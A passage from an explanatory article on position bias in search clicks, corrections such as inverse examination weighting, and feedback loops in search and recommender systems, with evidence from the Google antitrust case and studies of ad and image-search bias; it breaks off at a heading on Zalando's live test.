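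In the swapped condition, when the result that the judges preferred was on top, students who clicked on only one of the top two results chose it 15 times out of 16. When it was in second place, they chose it 7 times out of 17 (P = 0.003). The evidence is somewhat weaker than the P value suggests, because the second phase had usable eye recordings from only 16 students across the three conditions, and the test treats repeated clicks by the same student as independent.

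### When 45 looks like more than 55

Suppose 100 people enter the same query. Result A is preferred by 55 of them and result B by 45, and each person clicks their preferred result if they see it. Everyone looks at the top result, but only 40% look at the second.

| Order shown | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | Searches without a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 55 | 18 | 27 |
| B first | 22 | 45 | 33 |

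When B is listed first, it gets two thirds of the clicks and looks like the favourite, although only a minority prefer it. An engine that learned from these clicks would keep B on top. More searches wouldn't correct this, since a million people would produce 450,000 clicks on B and 220,000 on A. The distortion also arises without anyone misjudging anything, unlike the error when an annotator mistakes a harmless message for an offensive one.

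### Dividing each click by the chance of examination

Clicks still contain useful information. In the first phase of the eye-tracking study, when a student skipped one result and clicked on a lower one, the judges also judged the lower one better 81% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) that such comparisons can only contradict the existing order, so a model trained on them tends to reverse the ranking.

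They propose a different correction, which gives more weight to clicks in positions that few people examine. Let r_d be 1 if a searcher finds result d relevant and 0 otherwise. The loss for a ranking is the sum of rank(d) × r_d, so it is smallest when the relevant results are at the top. The log doesn't contain r_d, but the researchers estimate the loss from the clicks:

estimated loss = sum over clicked results d of rank(d) / θ_k

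Here rank(d) is the result's position in the ranking under evaluation, and k is where it stood when the searcher clicked on it. If searchers click on every relevant result they examine and on nothing else, a relevant result adds rank(d)/θ_k with probability θ_k and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore

θ_k × rank(d)/θ_k + (1 − θ_k) × 0 = rank(d)

The examination probability cancels out, so the estimate is right on average wherever the engine originally put the result.

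In the example with B first, the correction leaves B's 45 clicks unchanged and turns A's 22 into 22/0.4, or 55. With A first, it turns B's 18 clicks into 18/0.4, or 45. After the correction, both logs show 55 clicks for A and 45 for B.

The correction also changes the ranking that training selects. With the raw clicks from the page that showed B first, the loss is 45 × 1 + 22 × 2 = 89 if B stays on top and 22 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 112 if A moves there, so training would keep B on top. With the weighted clicks, the losses are 155 and 145, so training would put A on top.

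The method uses only clicked results, so it doesn't require knowing why somebody didn't click. It can also handle some careless clicking. If people click on a fixed fraction of the irrelevant results they examine, regardless of position, the best ranking still has the lowest estimated loss on average. But like weighting for groups or populations, the method can't make up for missing data, such as clicks on a relevant result that nobody looks at.

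The researchers first tested the method on clicks simulated from search results that experts had rated for Yahoo. As the number of clicks grew, the corrected model approached the performance of a model trained directly on the experts' ratings, while the uncorrected model hardly improved.

They then tried the correction on a working search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks. To compare the corrected and uncorrected models, they mixed the two models' results in one list and checked which model's results drew more clicks. The corrected model won 95 comparisons, lost 60 and tied 102 (P = 0.006).

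### Estimating who looked where

The correction requires the examination probabilities, or at least their ratios. One way to get them is to shuffle the results for some users. Every position then has equally relevant results on average, so differences in click rates between positions must come from examination. However, shuffling gives those users worse results.

A less disruptive experiment swaps the top result with one from a lower position. In the example, A gets 55 clicks in first place and 22 in second, so the missing examination probability for second place, relative to first, is 22/55, or 0.4. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the scientific search engine's top result with one from a randomly chosen position among the first 21. They estimated examination probabilities as low as about 0.12 relative to the top position.

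Developers can sometimes avoid an experiment by using results that have already appeared in several positions, perhaps because the company was testing two rankers. They can also estimate examination (θ) and relevance (γ) together by finding the values that make the recorded clicks most probable. Ai and colleagues instead train two models together, using each to correct the other.

These methods need results to change position. Suppose the engine always shows A first and B second, and 18% of searchers click B. It could be that 40% of searchers look at second place and 45% of those want B, or that 60% look and 30% of those want it. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines this problem in models that estimate relevance and examination separately, and suggests that it may help explain why such models get worse when the engine that collected their data gets better.

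Engines usually put better results higher, so the click rate falls faster down the page than examination does, as Demsyn-Jones (2024) explains in *Position bias in features*. Using the average click rate at each position to estimate examination therefore underestimates how often users examine lower results. In the example with A first, the click rates of 55% and 18% suggest an examination probability of 0.33 for second place. Dividing B's 18 clicks by this ratio gives 55, so B, the minority's choice, appears to tie with A, the favourite.

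### The cost in variance

As with weights for groups of patients, these weights make the estimates noisier. For a result of relevance γ in a position with examination probability θ, the variance of one search's weighted click is

variance = γ/θ − γ²

For B, with γ = 0.45, the variance is 0.25 in first place, 0.92 in second, and 4.3 in a position that only 10% of searchers examine. Over 100 searches, the typical error in B's corrected count is therefore 5, 10 and 21 clicks, respectively. Even in second place, the error is as large as the true difference between A and B.

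A common remedy, called clipping, raises every examination probability below some minimum to that minimum. This reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias. With a minimum of 0.5, A's 22 clicks in second place become 44, so B stays just ahead with 45.

In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected model did better than the corrected model without clipping when there were few clicks, and clipping improved the corrected model. Overestimating the examination probabilities also hurt their method less than underestimating them, which gives clicks in low positions too much weight. Demsyn-Jones studied a related use of the correction, in which each document's past click rate becomes an input to the ranking model. In several simulated conditions, the corrected rate worked worse than the raw one, and Demsyn-Jones suggests giving the model both.

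### Trust in the top result

In the examination model, people who look at a result judge it the same way in any position. The eye-tracking study casts doubt on this, because students looked at the top two results about equally often but still clicked the first more often. The researchers suggested that students trusted Google to put the best result on top.

Suppose B is first, and 10 of the 55 people who prefer A click on B because they trust the engine. B then gets 55 clicks. Only 40% of the remaining 45 people look at the second result, so A gets 18. Dividing by the correct examination probabilities gives 55 for B and 45 for A, the reverse of people's actual preferences. The log would be the same if 55 people had preferred B and nobody had clicked out of trust.

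To allow for trust, the model can let the second probability depend on position as well:

P(click) = P(searcher examines position k) × P(click | relevance of d, position k)

Developers then have more to estimate, because swapping results no longer gives one ratio per position. A result that few people want gains proportionally more clicks from being ranked first than a popular one does.

A click also partly reflects how good the other results on the page are. In the reversed condition, students clicked on less relevant results than in the original order. Some models allow for this, such as the cascade model, which assumes that people read from the top, click on the first relevant result and stop. In tests on a large set of real clicks, Hager and colleagues found that some of these more complex models could rank results better than the usual version of the examination model.

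*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing corrections can't measure how much bias remains. Its method estimates how much bias gets into the model's relevance scores and penalises that bias during training. This improved rankings on standard benchmarks, especially when position bias and trust bias interacted strongly.

### Tests on Baidu's search logs

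Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulations, in which researchers generate clicks from a model of user behaviour they chose. In 2022, researchers released a dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu that allows a harder test. It contains more than 1.2 billion real search sessions and experts' relevance ratings for about 7,000 queries. In the first experiments on it, four corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

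Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, repeated the comparison after finding problems in the original work, such as its use of a preset estimate of position bias instead of one measured at Baidu. They estimated the bias in four ways and got broadly similar results, with a strong bias concentrated at the top of the page. Models that accounted for this bias also predicted clicks better.

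But most corrections brought little or no improvement on the experts' ratings when the researchers trained small models on fixed descriptions of each query and result, and some made the ranking worse. Training whole language models from scratch produced larger differences in both directions. The table gives each model's score for its top ten results, which is higher when results that experts rated as relevant appear near the top. "Pointwise" training considers each result separately, while "listwise" training compares the results on a page.

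| Training method | Correction | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.25 |
| Pointwise | Separate models of relevance and examination | 7.46 |
| Pointwise | Inverse examination weighting | 6.30 |
| Listwise | None | 8.48 |
| Listwise | Inverse examination weighting | 7.45 |
| Listwise | Ai and colleagues' joint method | 7.80 |

Random ordering scored about 6.69, so pointwise training with inverse weighting did worse than chance. The best model used no correction. The researchers trained only one language model with each method, using standard settings, so tuning might change how the methods rank. But the small models, which they tuned extensively and trained five times each, also showed no consistent benefit from correction. BM25, a traditional word-matching formula, ranked results better than any of the small models trained on clicks.

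Several explanations are possible. Baidu's users may behave in more complicated ways than the examination model allows. The engine's ranking was already good, which leaves less to learn from its clicks. The training data contain only results that made the top ten, whereas the experts also rated results from much further down. Only 12.7% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Experts and users may also disagree about what is relevant, in which case a model could serve users better without scoring higher on the experts' ratings.

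That last possibility makes the Baidu results harder to compare with the earlier success on the scientific search engine. The earlier test measured examination by swapping results and evaluated the models on users' clicks, while the Baidu test had no planned swaps and evaluated them on experts' ratings. Hager and colleagues also warn that Baidu doesn't represent all search engines. Still, the results show that a correction that works on simulated clicks may not improve a real ranking.

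### Newer labels and corrections

*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared clicks with labels from a language model, using Baidu's data and another Chinese dataset. A language model can judge a result that no user has seen. Ranking models trained on its labels did better on less common queries and at recognising irrelevant results. Those trained on clicks did better on common queries, apparently because clicks reflect qualities such as a site's authority that are hard to judge from the text. Combining the two kinds of label improved rankings for both common and less common queries, so clicks are worth keeping even where other labels are easy to get.

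*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) tests another method on simulated and Baidu clicks. The method first models how the old engine ranked the results, then uses the part of the ranking that this model can't explain to correct the clicks. A later summary, *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), reports that it produces better rankings than existing corrections. The summary also warns that developers who choose a model's settings by how well it predicts raw clicks may pick a worse ranker, because those clicks have the same position bias as the training data.

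*Isotonic Layer* (2026) compares two ways to correct for an item's position in a live test of a recommendation system. The first, position dropout, gives the model each item's position in training, except in 15% of cases, and leaves it out when the model makes recommendations. It did not significantly improve any of the main measures of user activity. The second uses a two-part model to separate relevance from position, and it produced significant improvements. Yet when developers tested the relevance part on logged clicks, its AUC was only 0.01% higher than the existing system's, so that test alone would have given them little reason to use it.

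## How retraining on clicks amplifies prevailing preferences

A search engine that learns from clicks also influences later clicks through its rankings. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs affect the data later used to train or judge it.

People claim that such a loop enlarges an existing majority, so that a result 55% of users prefer ends up with nearly all the attention. They also claim that a loop can preserve an accidental lead, so that a result stays on top because it started there or got a few lucky clicks, even if most people would prefer another. A loop can enlarge a majority without preserving an accidental lead.

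### From 50% to 88% in ten rounds

Suppose a search engine shows each user one of two results, A or B, and the user clicks only if it is the one they prefer. Of these users, 55% prefer A and 45% prefer B, and their preferences never change. After each round of searches, the engine retrains and sets each result's exposure (the share of users who see it) equal to its share of that round's clicks.

If A's exposure is x, a fraction 0.55x of users click on A and 0.45(1 − x) click on B. The odds of seeing A in the next round are therefore

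new odds = 0.55x / (0.45(1 − x)) = (55/45) × old odds

Starting from equal exposure, the odds that a user sees A after ten rounds are (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of users see A. Each round of retraining counts the preference for A again, even though the earlier clicks already reflected it.

After ten rounds, only 12% of the people who prefer B see it. People who prefer B are 45% of users but supply only 10% of the next round's clicks, so the loop also shrinks their share of the training data. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a similar process in which people who get less relevant recommendations use the system less. Meanwhile, total clicks rise from 50 to 54 per 100 searches, so a developer who watches only the click rate will see an improvement.

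Dividing each result's clicks by its exposure, as corrections for position bias do, would give 55 and 45 in every round and stop the compounding. But if the engine then showed everyone only the higher-scoring result, A's exposure would jump to 100% immediately. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even perfectly accurate predictions can lead to very unequal exposure, since a small difference in score can make a large difference in visibility.

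The loop is much slower if the engine counts all clicks so far, because each new round is then a smaller part of the total.

| Rounds completed | A's exposure, using the last round's clicks | A's exposure, using all clicks so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 73% | 61% |
| 10 | 88% | 64% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |

With cumulative counts and the same number of searches in each round, A would need about 17,000 rounds to reach 88%.

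A bad start is not permanent in this loop. If the engine retrains on the last round's clicks and at first shows A to only 10% of users, A still overtakes B after 11 rounds.

### When an early lead decides the outcome

These calculations use averages, as if each round had a huge number of users. When there are few clicks, chance can matter more than preference. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn, which *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) compares to how attention accumulates on online platforms. The urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another with the same letter. Each draw represents a click, which makes the engine more likely to show that result again.

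Suppose users like A and B equally. The chance that the first two draws are both A is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two B's is also 1/3, and so is the chance of one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of n draws in which A comes up a times has probability a!(n − a)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(a!(n − a)!) such sequences. The product is 1/(n + 1), so every possible number of A's is equally likely. As balls accumulate, A's share settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In about one run in five, one of two equally liked results ends up with more than 90% of the exposure.

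If 55% of users prefer A, its share eventually approaches 100%, but an early lead for B can last a long time. If B leads by 30 clicks to 10, A typically does not catch up until each has about 4,200 clicks.

Lock-in can be permanent if exposure depends more steeply on popularity. Suppose the engine picks results at random until somebody clicks, and from then on always shows the result with more clicks. Whichever result gets the first click is then shown every time, and 45% of the time that result is B.

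When a page lists both results, lock-in can happen without luck. In the earlier example, where 40% of searchers looked at the second result, raw clicks kept B on top, and they would have done so as long as fewer than 82% (45/55) looked. If 80% of searchers preferred A, however, then at that 40% rate A would get 32 clicks per 100 searchers from second place, against B's 20, and move up. Lock-in is therefore most likely between results of similar quality.

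Mathematical work on popularity also finds that the outcome depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives a condition for lock-in when people tend to follow the majority. If 45% choose an option when both are equally popular, its disadvantage is 1 − 2 × 0.45, or 0.10. If the pull of the majority is greater than that, the weaker option could end with more than half the market. In *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026) prove that when channels have no intrinsic quality to attract users, one channel eventually gets all the popularity. When every channel has some intrinsic quality, initial popularity doesn't affect the long-run outcome. They add that early popularity can still have a strong influence when differences in quality are small.

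### The Music Lab experiment

It is hard to tell whether a hit song succeeded through merit or luck, because we see only one history of each song. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment that ran the same market several times. The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands.

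Two experiments each had about 7,000 participants. In each, a fifth of the participants chose songs without knowing what anyone else had done. The researchers divided the rest at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people. These participants could see how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order, so the download counts were the only sign of popularity. In the second, each world's songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, as results would on a search engine that ranked by clicks.

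The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, the coefficient was higher in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and it was higher in the second experiment than in the first.

Visible popularity also made success harder to predict. The researchers measured this by how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. Some difference would arise by chance in groups of this size, so for comparison they repeatedly split the independent participants into random halves, each about as large as one world. Songs' shares differed more between worlds than between halves (P < 0.01 in the first experiment and P < 0.001 in the second).

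Quality, measured by a song's popularity among the independent participants, still affected how well the song did. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one, because the participants differed. In the first experiment, 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second. The second experiment also can't separate the effects of a song's position and its download count, which search engines don't normally display. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and critics also influence people and people can discuss their choices.

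A follow-up with 12,207 participants tested whether false popularity could become real. According to *Leading the Herd astray*, the researchers showed participants an inverted version of the songs' true popularity, and most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false figures. But the inversion was not self-fulfilling for the market as a whole.

### Do search engines entrench popular pages?

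In the early 2000s, researchers worried that search engines were keeping new websites obscure. Google and its competitors ranked pages partly by PageRank, which scores a page by how many others link to it and how important those pages are. People who find a page through a search engine may link to it, which raises its rank further, so links could create a feedback loop just as clicks can.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared how many links pointed to each of 7.8 million pages. The 20% of pages that had the most links at the start gained more than 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none. Popular pages would also gain more links if people found pages only by following links, so this result doesn't show that search engines were responsible.

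To estimate the effect of search engines, Cho and Roy compared two models. In one, people find pages only by following links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity. In the other, people find pages only through a search engine. Data from the search engine AltaVista suggested that clicks fell with a result's rank to the power 3/2, and a large sample of the web showed a similar relation between rank and PageRank. Combining the two gives

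visits ∝ rank^(−3/2) ∝ (popularity^(−3/2))^(−3/2) = popularity^(9/4)

A page nine times as popular as another therefore gets 140 times as many visits from searchers, instead of nine times. The researchers then considered a page that every visitor would like but that only one person in 100 million likes at first. It took less than 25 units of time to become popular without search engines and 1,650 with them, about 66 times as long.

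In the model, search engines delay an obscure page's popularity but don't prevent it, since even obscure pages get a few visits. The result also depends heavily on the page's initial popularity. If one person in a million liked the page at first, it would become popular in about 5 units of time with search engines and 18 without, by the same formulas. Search engines in this model therefore hold back the most obscure pages but speed up those that already have a modest following.

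Cho and Roy also assumed that the engine always returns the same pages in the same order. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues argued in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias* (2006) that this assumption was the main problem. They compared the number of links to each of 28,164 sites with the site's traffic, recorded by a browser toolbar. If people only followed links, doubling the links to a site should double its traffic. Under Cho and Roy's search model, traffic should increase almost fivefold. In the data, it grew by a factor of only about 1.7 over much of the range.

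Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to people searching for many different things. A page ranked in the middle of a million has almost no chance of attracting a click. But if a specific query matches only that page and nine others chosen at random, the page will on average rank about fifth. When they adjusted the search model to include how many results real queries return, it reproduced the observed traffic well.

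The two papers are partly about different questions. Cho and Roy suggest reading their model as describing a single query, such as "XML", and popular pages could still become entrenched there even if varied queries spread traffic across the web as a whole. Fortunato and colleagues measured sites at one point in time, so they could not observe whether a new page's rank limited how popular it became. They also acknowledge other possible explanations, such as people being less inclined to link to pages that search engines already make easy to find.

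### Simulations of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest products, songs or videos based on past behaviour, create similar loops. Researchers can rarely control a commercial system for long, so many simulate one instead.

Simulations can measure the variety in each user's choices or the variety across all users, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose ten customers each buy ten units of a single product, and no two customers buy the same one. A recommender then persuades all of them to buy two units each of the same five products. Each customer now buys five different products instead of one, but the number of different products bought across all customers falls from ten to five.

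*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation based on the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers. Each simulated customer followed a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender retrained monthly for two years.

The researchers compared simulations in which customers never followed recommendations with simulations in which they always did. Following recommendations spread individual customers' purchases more evenly, lowering the average Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, total sales became more concentrated.

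A feedback loop can make people's choices more or less alike, depending on the type of recommender. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products, and customers' purchases became more than twice as similar to one another. With NeuMF, the most accurate system in the study, similarity fell by a third and total sales ended up about as concentrated as they would have been without recommendations.

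*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a later simulation study, added data on music listening and followed the results month by month. At the end of the two years, each user's variety was again mostly greater at higher adoption rates. But at any given adoption rate, each user's variety declined over time. Researchers could therefore conclude that recommendations broaden people's tastes if they compare only the final results, or that the loop narrows them if they follow users over time.

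The recommender may not have caused the decline, which appeared at every adoption rate, including zero. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options were generally popular items and another 40% were items they had often chosen before. These assumptions could narrow their choices even without recommendations.

The researchers' measure of variety also affects the result. They calculate each person's Gini coefficient using only the items that person has already chosen, and it measures how evenly the choices are spread among those items. Someone who plays two artists ten times each scores 0, the most diverse score possible. If that person then tries eight new artists once each, the score rises to 0.51, which counts as less diverse.

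The effect on concentration across all users depended on both the recommender and the data. With the Amazon data, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for total sales from 0.71 to 0.95 as the adoption rate rose from zero to one. With the music data, changes were generally small, and the extra plays for top-ranked music came mainly from people who already listened to it. In both cases, concentration grew more slowly over time.

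Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used language models instead of a formula to simulate users' choices. They gave each simulated user a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history and updated it periodically so that preferences could change. They retrained the recommenders after each of 15 rounds.

The study compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which represent each product as a sequence of codes and recommend products by generating these sequences. The generative systems generally kept showing each user a wider range of products, and different users' recommendations became alike more slowly. However, the codes they generated could still become less varied over time, especially when the researchers built the codes from patterns in customers' behaviour instead of product descriptions. Larger models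 kept more variety.

The simulated users had to choose one item from every list, an adoption rate of one. The study therefore can't show what happens when people ignore recommendations or find products on their own.

### Showing some results at random

An engine can weaken the loop by choosing some of the results it shows at random. Suppose that in the two-result example, the engine shows 10% of users A or B at random and divides the rest between A and B in proportion to the last round's clicks. A's overall exposure then settles at 79% instead of approaching 100%. If 20% of users see a random result, it settles at 67%. The engine loses few clicks in this example. It gets about 53 per 100 searches with 10% random results and 52 with 20%, compared with 55 if it showed everyone A.

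Random results can also reveal that the wrong result is on top, but only if the engine compares clicks per appearance instead of total clicks. Suppose it has locked in B and now shows a random result in 100 of every 1,000 searches. B appears 950 times and gets about 428 clicks, while A appears 50 times and gets about 28. B still has far more clicks in total, but it gets clicked in 45% of its appearances and A in 55%, so an engine that compares these rates will put A on top.

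Once A is on top, continuing to show random results loses about 5 clicks per 1,000 searches. If the alternative were a result that only 5% of users want, it would lose 25. The difference between A and B would reach twice its typical error after about 400 random appearances in total, so rare queries may never provide enough evidence.

Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) developed a version of this idea for search engines in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*. Their method puts pages that no monitored user has visited in a separate, randomly ordered list. It fills each place on the results page with the next page from that list 10% of the time, and with the next most popular page otherwise. The engine can keep the most popular page in first place, since people who search for "Carnegie Mellon", for example, expect the university's site there.

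New pages are often worse than the ones they displace, so the researchers measured the average quality of the pages people visited over a long period. In simulations of a community with 10,000 pages and 1,000 searches a day, moderate randomness raised this average, because good new pages became popular sooner. Some users see poor new pages as a result, but later users benefit from the good ones that the randomness helps to uncover.

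The researchers also ran a 45-day test with 962 volunteers on a website of jokes and quotations. The site showed about half the volunteers items in order of popularity, and for the rest it placed new items just below 20th place. The share of votes rating an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group. This result supports giving new items a chance to be seen, but it doesn't directly test random placement, because the new items always entered at the same position.

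Adding random results brought little benefit but did little harm in simulations where people visited the average page about 1,000 times a day. With that much traffic, users discovered good pages anyway.

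## Click and rating loops in working systems

A complete feedback loop has three links: a system's outputs change what people click, buy or rate; those actions enter the training data; and the retrained system's outputs shift as a result. Researchers can follow all three in a simulation, but companies rarely publish their logs, so evidence from working systems usually covers only one or two.

### How Google uses clicks

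The best public evidence that clicks affect a major search engine's rankings comes from a US antitrust case against Google, in which witnesses testified about how Google ranks results. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements, such as those that made it the default search engine in browsers.

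The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) uses this testimony in its remedies decision to describe several Google systems. Navboost adds up users' interactions with the web results for each query, and one witness called it "just a giant table". A larger system, Glue, also covers the maps, images and other features on the page. Its data include the query, the user's location and device, the results shown, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on the page. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of this data, which its rival Bing would need more than 17 years to match.

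A newer ranking model, RankEmbed, learns from part of 70 days of search logs and from scores given by human raters. It uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed but produces better results, and is especially helpful for rare queries.

So clicks almost certainly influence Google's rankings, but other signals do too. Google's measure of a page's quality comes mostly from the page itself and from PageRank, the link-based score described earlier. Signals like these can slow a click loop if they rank pages differently than clicks do. Google also has a popularity signal, which two exhibits suggest is based on links and on visits recorded by its Chrome browser. That signal could create its own loop, like the one Cho and Roy modelled for links.

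The court did find a feedback loop, but in competition between search engines rather than between results. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment, calls it a "flywheel". Google's agreements brought it more queries, data from those queries improved its results, and better results attracted more users. This could happen even if Google corrected perfectly for the effect of position on clicks, because a rival with far fewer clicks would still have noisier estimates.

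The case didn't depend on whether a result stays at the top of Google because it started there. To find out, researchers would have to move some results up or down at random and follow them through later rounds of training.

### The order to share click data

In September 2025 the court ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, up to a limit the court would set later. Google doesn't have to share the models or the ranking signals they produce.

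The court refused to include the data used to train Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google doesn't use clicks and queries in Gemini's initial training because it decided that doing so wasn't worthwhile. It does use some "Search data" to train a model that helps write the AI summaries above its search results, but the government never established what those data were or how much they mattered.

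Competitors would receive clicks on results that Google had already ranked. Google's expert witness, computer scientist James Allan, testified that a competitor could train a language model on the data to mimic Google's rankings. The court thought this concern overstated, partly because Allan did not claim that a competitor could match Google's quality, and because the order was meant to help competitors improve.

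A rival that trained on Google's clicks without correction would also learn their position bias. The Glue data include ranking information, so the rival could try to correct for position. But it couldn't swap results on Google's pages to measure how many people look at each position.

The final judgment, issued in December 2025, requires competitors to renew their certification every year. They may not sell or pass on the data without permission, and may use it only to serve users through a search engine, search advertising or a generative AI product. The court warned that even with privacy safeguards, the data would probably contain highly sensitive information about individuals.

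Google asked the judge to postpone the data sharing while it appealed. It argued that sharing might expose trade secrets that it could not recover even if it won its appeal, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In May 2026 the judge refused for the time being because sharing was still months away. The judge wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm that sharing might cause, as reported in MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026).

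The government and Google have both appealed in the Google search monopoly case. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google asked the court in October to overturn the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly requested oral arguments as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

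If competitors receive the data, comparing their search results before and after could show how much Google's clicks improve another engine. But the effect may be small. According to a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the court narrowed the government's data-sharing proposals so much that they may be ineffective.

### Advertisements for arrest records

Search engines also learn from clicks on advertisements. For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 full names on Google.com and Reuters.com, which both showed ads supplied by Google. The first names were ones given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. Many searches produced ads for public-records companies. Some of these ads were worded neutrally, while others suggested that the person had an arrest record, with text such as "Arrested?" after the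 name.

On Reuters.com, the word "arrest" appeared in 60% of one company's advertisements for names associated with Black people, compared with 48% for names associated with white people. Sweeney calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. For the names DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, the share was at least 81% on both sites. Exceptions included Dustin, a mostly white name that drew arrest advertisements in 81% of searches on one site and 100% on the other. The advertisements appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for anyone of that name.

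A click loop could explain this pattern. Google let an advertiser supply several texts for the same search, showed them equally often at first, and then favoured the ones that drew more clicks. If users were more likely to click on the arrest text after searching for a Black-associated name, Google's system would have learned to show it more often for those names, even if nobody at Google or the advertiser had chosen texts by race.

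But the advertiser could also have supplied more of the arrest texts for Black-associated names. The advertiser told Sweeney that it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. Google denied that its advertising system used racial profiling. Sweeney had neither the click records nor the advertiser's settings, so she could not tell which explanation was right.

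Her study therefore establishes that the system showed different mixes of texts for the two groups of names, but not that clicks caused the difference. A record of the campaign's first few weeks would have been much more informative. Learning from clicks would be the likely cause if both groups had received the same mix at first and then diverged as clicks accumulated, but not if they had differed from the first day.

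### Gender in image searches

A loop continues only if the system's outputs also affect people. The best experiments on this effect concern pictures of men and women in image searches.

For *Propagation of Societal Gender Inequality by Internet Search Algorithms* (2022), Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio searched Google Images for "person" in the main languages of 37 countries. Countries with more gender inequality on a standard international index tended to get a higher proportion of pictures of men. The engine could have learned this difference from clicks, but the pictures available in each language probably differed too, so the correlation doesn't show the cause.

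The researchers then asked nearly 400 Americans about occupations that few people know, such as peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a cutter of gemstones). At first, participants tended to assume a man was more likely to do these jobs. Some then saw search results in which about 90% of the people were men, as in the most unequal countries, and others saw roughly equal numbers of men and women. Participants who saw mostly men kept their original assumption, while those who saw equal numbers moved away from it and were also more willing to choose a woman when asked whom they would hire.

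The male-dominated images thus seem to have preserved a bias participants already had, rather than creating one. People's views of perukers may also be easier to influence than their views of doctors or nurses, whom they have met.

For an earlier paper, *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson asked people to estimate the proportion of women in various familiar occupations. Two weeks later, the same people saw search results with an altered mix of men and women and made new estimates. On average, the images accounted for about 7% of the new estimate. Someone who believed that 30% of people in a job were women, and then saw a page where 70% were, would raise their estimate to about 33%. The experiment doesn't show whether repeated searches would add to this small shift.

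Kay and colleagues also found that people gave higher ratings to image search results that matched the stereotype of an occupation. If people also click on these images more often, a search engine that learns from clicks would tend to show more of them. But the researchers measured ratings in an experiment, not clicks on a working search engine.

*Online Images Amplify Gender Bias* (2024), by Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and colleagues, compared more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb with large collections of text. Across 3,495 social categories, such as occupations, the images generally had stronger associations with one gender than the text did, and they underrepresented women more.

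The researchers also ran an experiment with a nationally representative US sample of 450 people. Some used Google to find images of occupations, others looked for written descriptions, and a control group searched for unrelated things. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. Those who had searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who had searched for text. The image searchers also showed a stronger implicit association of men with science and women with the arts than the control group did, and this difference was still detectable three days later.

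This experiment tested the effect of searching for images instead of text, so it can't show how much a skewed page of images changes people compared with a balanced one. The other two experiments varied the mix of men and women. None of the three followed participants' later clicks into a search engine's training data, so they are evidence only for the human half of the loop.

### Zalando's live test

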